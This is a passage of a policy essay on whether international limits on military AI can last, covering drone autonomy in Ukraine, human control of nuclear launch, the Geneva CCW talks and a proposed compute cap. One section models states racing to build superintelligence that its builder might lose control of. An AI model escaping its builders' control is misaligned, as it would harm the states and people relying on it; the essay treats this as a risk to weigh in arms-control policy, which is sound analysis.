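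The Pentagon also objects to limits that others try to set. In February 2026 it broke with the AI company Anthropic, which would not let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials said they had no plans for either use but would not let a supplier make that decision. Like the Baltic defence ministers who left the mine treaty, they seem to have valued the freedom to choose at least as much as the weapon itself.

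In 2017, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted a shift towards "intelligent warfare". The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 call for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and of defences against them.

All this is good evidence of perceived value but measures it only roughly. Much of the money for autonomous systems buys airframes, boats and engines, and officials announcing a strategy have reason to sound confident. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that much of the hype about military AI goes beyond what armed forces invest in it. They still think the hype could make governments unwilling to rule anything out. It could also hide dangers, because people who believe a system has superhuman precision are less likely to worry about its mistakes.

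### What AI has shown in practice

Military AI has most clearly proved useful in work that does not involve choosing whom to kill. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an American army unit, using a system called Maven that helps find and manage targets, had matched the performance of the roughly 2,000 targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But they did this in exercises, where nobody was trying to destroy their computers or deceive their sensors.

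By many estimates, drones cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine, but people have flown most of them by remote control. Jamming can cut the radio link before a drone reaches its target, so some drones now carry software that keeps them on a target after the pilot has selected it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington institute CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

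At the midpoint of each range, the software adds 60 hits per 100 drones. Its marginal utility is smaller where a substitute works. Both armies also fly drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, which jammers cannot affect. If 60 of every 100 cable drones hit their targets (an invented figure), the software adds only 15 hits per 100 drones over the cable. The cable limits a drone's range and can snag, so the software is worth more over long distances.

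A person still picks the target in these attacks. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used only in select instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The evidence that AI helps guide weapons is therefore strong, but there is very little evidence of how much an army gains by letting AI choose the targets. This gap may not matter much to diplomats, since governments before both world wars acted on what they expected of submarines and bombers.

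### The case that AI will resist limits

In 2015, Crootof compared autonomous weapons with weapons that had been successfully banned and found that they had little in common. Of the twelve factors she listed, only the engagement of campaign groups favoured a ban. The others were irrelevant or inconclusive, or suggested that a ban would be resisted. Autonomous weapons can work where a person could not survive or react fast enough, so they have no full substitute. They need not cause unnecessary suffering, because autonomy is a way of delivering force and the weapons can fire ordinary bullets. She concluded that they resemble crossbows and submarines far more than blinding lasers.

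In her longer 2015 article, *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof also denies that the law contains any general principle against delegating such decisions to machines. If she is right, campaigners have to create a new standard, whereas opponents of expanding bullets could appeal to one that states had accepted in 1868.

Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, made a similar forecast for a different reason. He found signs of both tolerance and resistance to regulation, and thought resistance was stronger mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. Crootof expects states to refuse limits because the weapons work. If states refuse because they are unsure, as Watts thought, a disappointing record in war could make them more willing to accept limits.

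A rule that a person must approve every strike makes a drone more vulnerable, just as prize law made submarines easier to attack, because the drone must keep a radio link that the enemy can jam or trace. Britain made compliance more dangerous for submarines by arming its merchant ships, and an army can make human control riskier by buying better jammers. A state that followed the rule would then lose drones to an enemy with an interest in making the rule fail.

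This is a strong argument against requiring human approval for every attack, but a much weaker one against limiting uses of AI that do not depend on a radio link under fire. Crootof herself thought states might regulate weapons they would not ban, and proposed a framework treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and the spread of the weapons.

### The case for narrow limits

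Scharre and Lamberth agree that states will not give up military AI as a whole. They compare "no AI" to a late-nineteenth-century promise to fight without industrial technology. Such a promise would have been hopeless, and nobody could have said whether it covered civilian railways that carried troops. But governments did limit particular products of industrial chemistry and engineering, and some of those limits lasted.

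One recommendation is that a rule on a new technology describe what the weapon is for, because states cannot predict the technical details. The laser ban did this by forbidding lasers intended to blind. The 1899 declaration on gas covered only gas delivered by projectiles, and Germany released gas from cylinders instead.

Verification is harder for AI than for most weapons. A "smart" bomb can look like a "dumb" one, and an army could install forbidden software after inspectors leave. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting features that outsiders can see. For example, a government worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software.

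As that suggestion shows, a ban that is easier to verify can also require armies to give up more marginal utility. A ban on all small armed drones would be fairly easy to check, but it would now take away one of the most important weapons of the war in Ukraine. Armies would lose much less from a ban on the hunting software alone, but a violation would be very difficult to prove.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has tried to limit how much military utility states would give up under its proposals. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes to prohibit only two kinds of autonomous weapons, those with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and to regulate the others. It would limit how long the permitted weapons operate, over how large an area and against what targets, and would keep them away from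 civilians.

The Red Cross cites the laser ban as proof that states can act before a weapon spreads. The precedent fits the prohibition on unpredictable weapons quite well, since commanders have little use for weapons whose effects they cannot foresee. China took a similar approach in a 2022 paper, which called autonomous weapons unacceptable if, among other things, nobody can stop them once they start and they cannot tell targets apart. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it might last without restraining anyone.

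### An AI that its builder cannot control

A third argument uses the utility thesis to support limits on AI. If the builder of a very capable AI would probably lose control of it, the AI would do the builder more harm than good, and a government that believes this should not want to build one. The argument mainly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

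Suppose that a state gains *G* if it builds such a system and keeps control, loses *L* if it does not, and puts the chance of losing control at *p*. Building the system alone is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative whenever

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 90, which are invented values, the threshold is 10 percent. A government that puts the risk at 20 percent expects to lose 10 by building, and one that puts it at 5 percent expects to gain 5.

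The choice is more complicated when a state has a rival. Suppose both governments put the risk at 20 percent, and a state loses 40 if its rival alone builds the system and keeps control of it. If both race, they take less care, which raises the risk to 30 percent, and each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows one state's expected result.

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
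| State abstains | 0 | −50 |
| State builds | −10 | −37.5 |

*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman from around the start of 2025, describes a race between two states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Each state would rather not build it if it is sure that the other will not, but would rather build than wait if it expects the other to go ahead. This differs from the usual problem in arms control, where each side does best by cheating while the other complies. The paper also argues that the assumptions that make such a race look attractive make it extremely dangerous.

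Vice-President JD Vance expressed the same distrust in May 2025. When asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of its AI. His answer suggests that believing AI was dangerous would not be enough to bring about a pause without some way to check that China had stopped too.

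The proposals for an agreement differ mainly in how they would supply that assurance. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Thousands of people signed within days, including leading AI researchers, but the statement did not explain how to enforce a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about losing control of AI, followed in November with a draft treaty built around verification. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could manage without a treaty, because each would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. That threat works only if governments can tell when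 a project is close, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep control of advanced AI by fairly ordinary means. They expect strict limits on who may develop it to concentrate power and make society more fragile. Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI.

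The history of weapons gives this third argument only modest support. Danger to the user has seldom been enough to make armies give up a weapon, because they first try to make it safer. After the wind blew gas back over British troops at Loos, Britain kept using gas but came to rely more on shells to deliver it. The Soviet Union turned smallpox into a weapon even though the disease could have spread back to its own population. Its leaders presumably thought vaccines and distance would protect them.

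A government may likewise believe that its own engineers can control what others cannot. Restraint would last only if every government able to build the system, including the most confident, thought the risk too high. Hegseth's strategy suggests that the US government does not, although he was writing about military AI in general, not superintelligence. China's official 2025 AI safety framework lists loss of human control among the risks, but Beijing has not slowed its developers because of it.

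### Human control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and included no way to check compliance.

A state that accepts this limit gives up speed. A computer could order a launch seconds after sensors reported an attack, while a president might have only minutes to decide. Speed matters to a government that fears losing its leaders or its missiles in a first strike, but such a government has good substitutes for it. It can hide missiles on submarines, move them on trucks, or authorise surviving commanders to fire.

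During the Cold War, long before anyone proposed the limit, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but chose one called Perimeter instead. By most accounts, Perimeter could pass the decision to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker if the leadership was dead. This is unusually good evidence that full automation has low marginal utility, because the Soviet government badly feared a first strike and still preferred to keep people involved.

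A state that alone violated limits on AI in nuclear command would gain little. Automatic retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a secret system would not serve its main purpose. It would also expose its owner to false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a rival probably could not see whether a state was complying with such limits. That matters less when neither side has much reason to cheat.

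The limit on automatic launch should therefore be durable, but it achieves less than it seems to because governments could still use AI to detect attacks and advise leaders. A president with six minutes to decide might approve whatever the computer recommended. Automatic launch could also become more useful if better sensors made submarines easy to find, since governments would then lose their best alternative to launching quickly.

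### Autonomous weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes wording for a ban on developing or using lethal autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase also appears in the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. A second proposed provision would allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships. A bus that soldiers have borrowed would not qualify, because it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

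The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. The machine would have to recognise a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also expects police forces, criminals and armed groups to acquire such weapons once armies have them.

An army that accepted the ban could still use autonomous weapons against vehicles and equipment. Against soldiers, it would have artillery and drones controlled by radio or cable. These are good substitutes where radio links work or the enemy is close, but poorer ones where jamming is heavy and the enemy attacks on foot in small groups, as Russian troops often have in Ukraine. In those conditions, the ban would cover the targets that matter most to the defender.

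A lone violator's gain from autonomy depends partly on whether it is short of pilots or drones. Suppose an army has 100 pilots who can each fly one attack a day. If it receives 100 drones a day, removing the pilots adds no attacks, but if it receives 1,000, autonomy could add up to 900. The gain is likely to grow as factories produce more drones, especially for a country with a small population facing a large enemy.

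Violators would also be hard to catch. A drone that recognises trucks needs only new software to recognise people, and the wreckage of the two versions could look the same. Soldiers can tell when someone has gassed them, but not whether a pilot was watching when a drone attacked them.

These weapons therefore resemble anti-personnel mines more than blinding lasers. States that feel safe might keep to a ban, but those that expect an invasion might leave it. The best argument that a ban could do better is stigma, since many people find it repellent for a machine to decide to kill a person. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

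### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, to which the laser ban was later added. A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 preparing elements for an agreement. One of its drafts, *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

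The group's draft report of July 2026 contained prohibitions and a requirement for human judgement and control, but neither of the provisions the Red Cross wanted to add. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, complained that states had not dealt with weapons that target people. Turkey wanted less than the draft contained. According to a United Nations transcript, it said that references to human control set no new legal standard and that the group's work should not lead to a binding agreement.

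The treaty's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that before the meeting, most members wanted to negotiate binding rules, and the chair proposed doing so within two years. The United States considered existing law sufficient, preferred guidelines, and suggested five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia had not announced a position but had resisted binding rules in the past. Britain, France and Germany proposed to negotiate first and settle the legal status later.

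The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Løvold (2026) writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* details how the wording of the proposed task changed during the week.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
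| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The final decision gives the experts until 2028 to draw up rules but does not settle whether the rules will be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the decision a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

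The outcome fits the prediction that the states with the most to gain from a weapon will resist a ban on it. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel, which all produce advanced weapons, opposed them. The majority's support is weaker evidence of restraint, because many of those countries have no such weapons to give up. But the opponents rejected any binding rule, even though the draft did not forbid weapons that target people, so their position does not show how much they value those weapons in particular.

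Some observers and former officers now want states to negotiate outside the UN framework, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. States that support a strict ban could then adopt one without Russian or American consent. The ban would not bind either country, but the United States has used very few mines since 1991 despite never joining the mine treaty. A treaty without the main military powers might create enough stigma to influence some of them, but the five withdrawals from the mine treaty suggest that this influence weakens when a government feels threatened.

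### A cap on the most capable systems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids anyone to train an AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. It would also require monitoring of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the cap, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. People could keep using existing AI that the coalition considered safe.

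This limit would require countries to give up far more than the other two would. A country that stopped developing better AI would lose scientific and economic gains as well as military ones, whereas scrapping a battleship did not slow medical research. Existing models and specialised systems for tasks such as designing drugs or finding submarines could serve as substitutes, and they may meet many present needs. Nobody knows how far they would fall short of more capable AI, because it has not been built.

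A lone violator's gain depends on the risk of losing control. If that risk is low, the violator might win a decisive advantage over every state that complied, which would make this the most tempting of the three limits to break. If the risk is high, the violator endangers itself and everyone else. Governments that disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about whether the limit is worth having, even if they want the same things.

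Cheating on a limit on the most capable AI systems would at least be easier to notice than a change in a drone's software, because these systems have needed large numbers of advanced chips and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Only a few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. Scharre and Lamberth describe how the United States used this bottleneck in 2020 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan. They also warn that export controls encourage the target country to build its own chip industry, which would make a later agreement harder to enforce.

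Better methods would gradually weaken a fixed cap on computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who stayed under the cap could, after two years, achieve what would at first have taken eight times the permitted computation. After four years, the multiple would be 64. The coalition would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into better methods, as the draft treaty also proposes. Inspectors would find it much harder to monitor researchers than data centres.

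The United States and China might also disagree about where to set the limit, as the naval powers did over their ratios. A freeze would preserve any lead the United States had when it began, while an equal cap on new training would let China catch up. Inspections of data centres could expose military and commercial secrets, a danger that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

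### Where the comparison with weapons fails

The record of weapons bans is a better guide to limits on a particular use of AI, such as automatic nuclear launch, than to limits on AI development as a whole. A submarine or a shell is a single kind of object, and a government can decide whether it wants one. AI, like electricity, can improve almost anything an army does, including supply, repairs and intelligence, so its total value is a poor measure of the value of any one use.

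The value of AI is also changing unusually fast. Admirals had decades to learn what submarines could do. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth thought it unclear whether the leading laboratories' spending on computing was worthwhile, and four years later governments treat large data centres as strategic assets. The experts in Geneva have until 2028 to draft their rules, and by then the weapons may be worth much more or less to the states concerned. An estimate of marginal utility that is accurate when governments sign a rule could be out of date before the rule takes effect.

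Early rules have one advantage because, as Scharre and Lamberth note, armed forces give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it or it has defenders inside the bureaucracy. But governments also hesitate to renounce a weapon before they know its value.

The closest historical parallel to AI may be the chemical industry. States kept chlorine for treating water and banned it as a weapon, and inspectors now visit factories to check that nobody is making weapons. This works partly because a chemical weapon needs a filled shell or cylinder, which is different from the chlorine at a waterworks. But an AI model that finds software flaws for a company to repair may be the same model an army uses to attack a power grid, with no separate production step to inspect.
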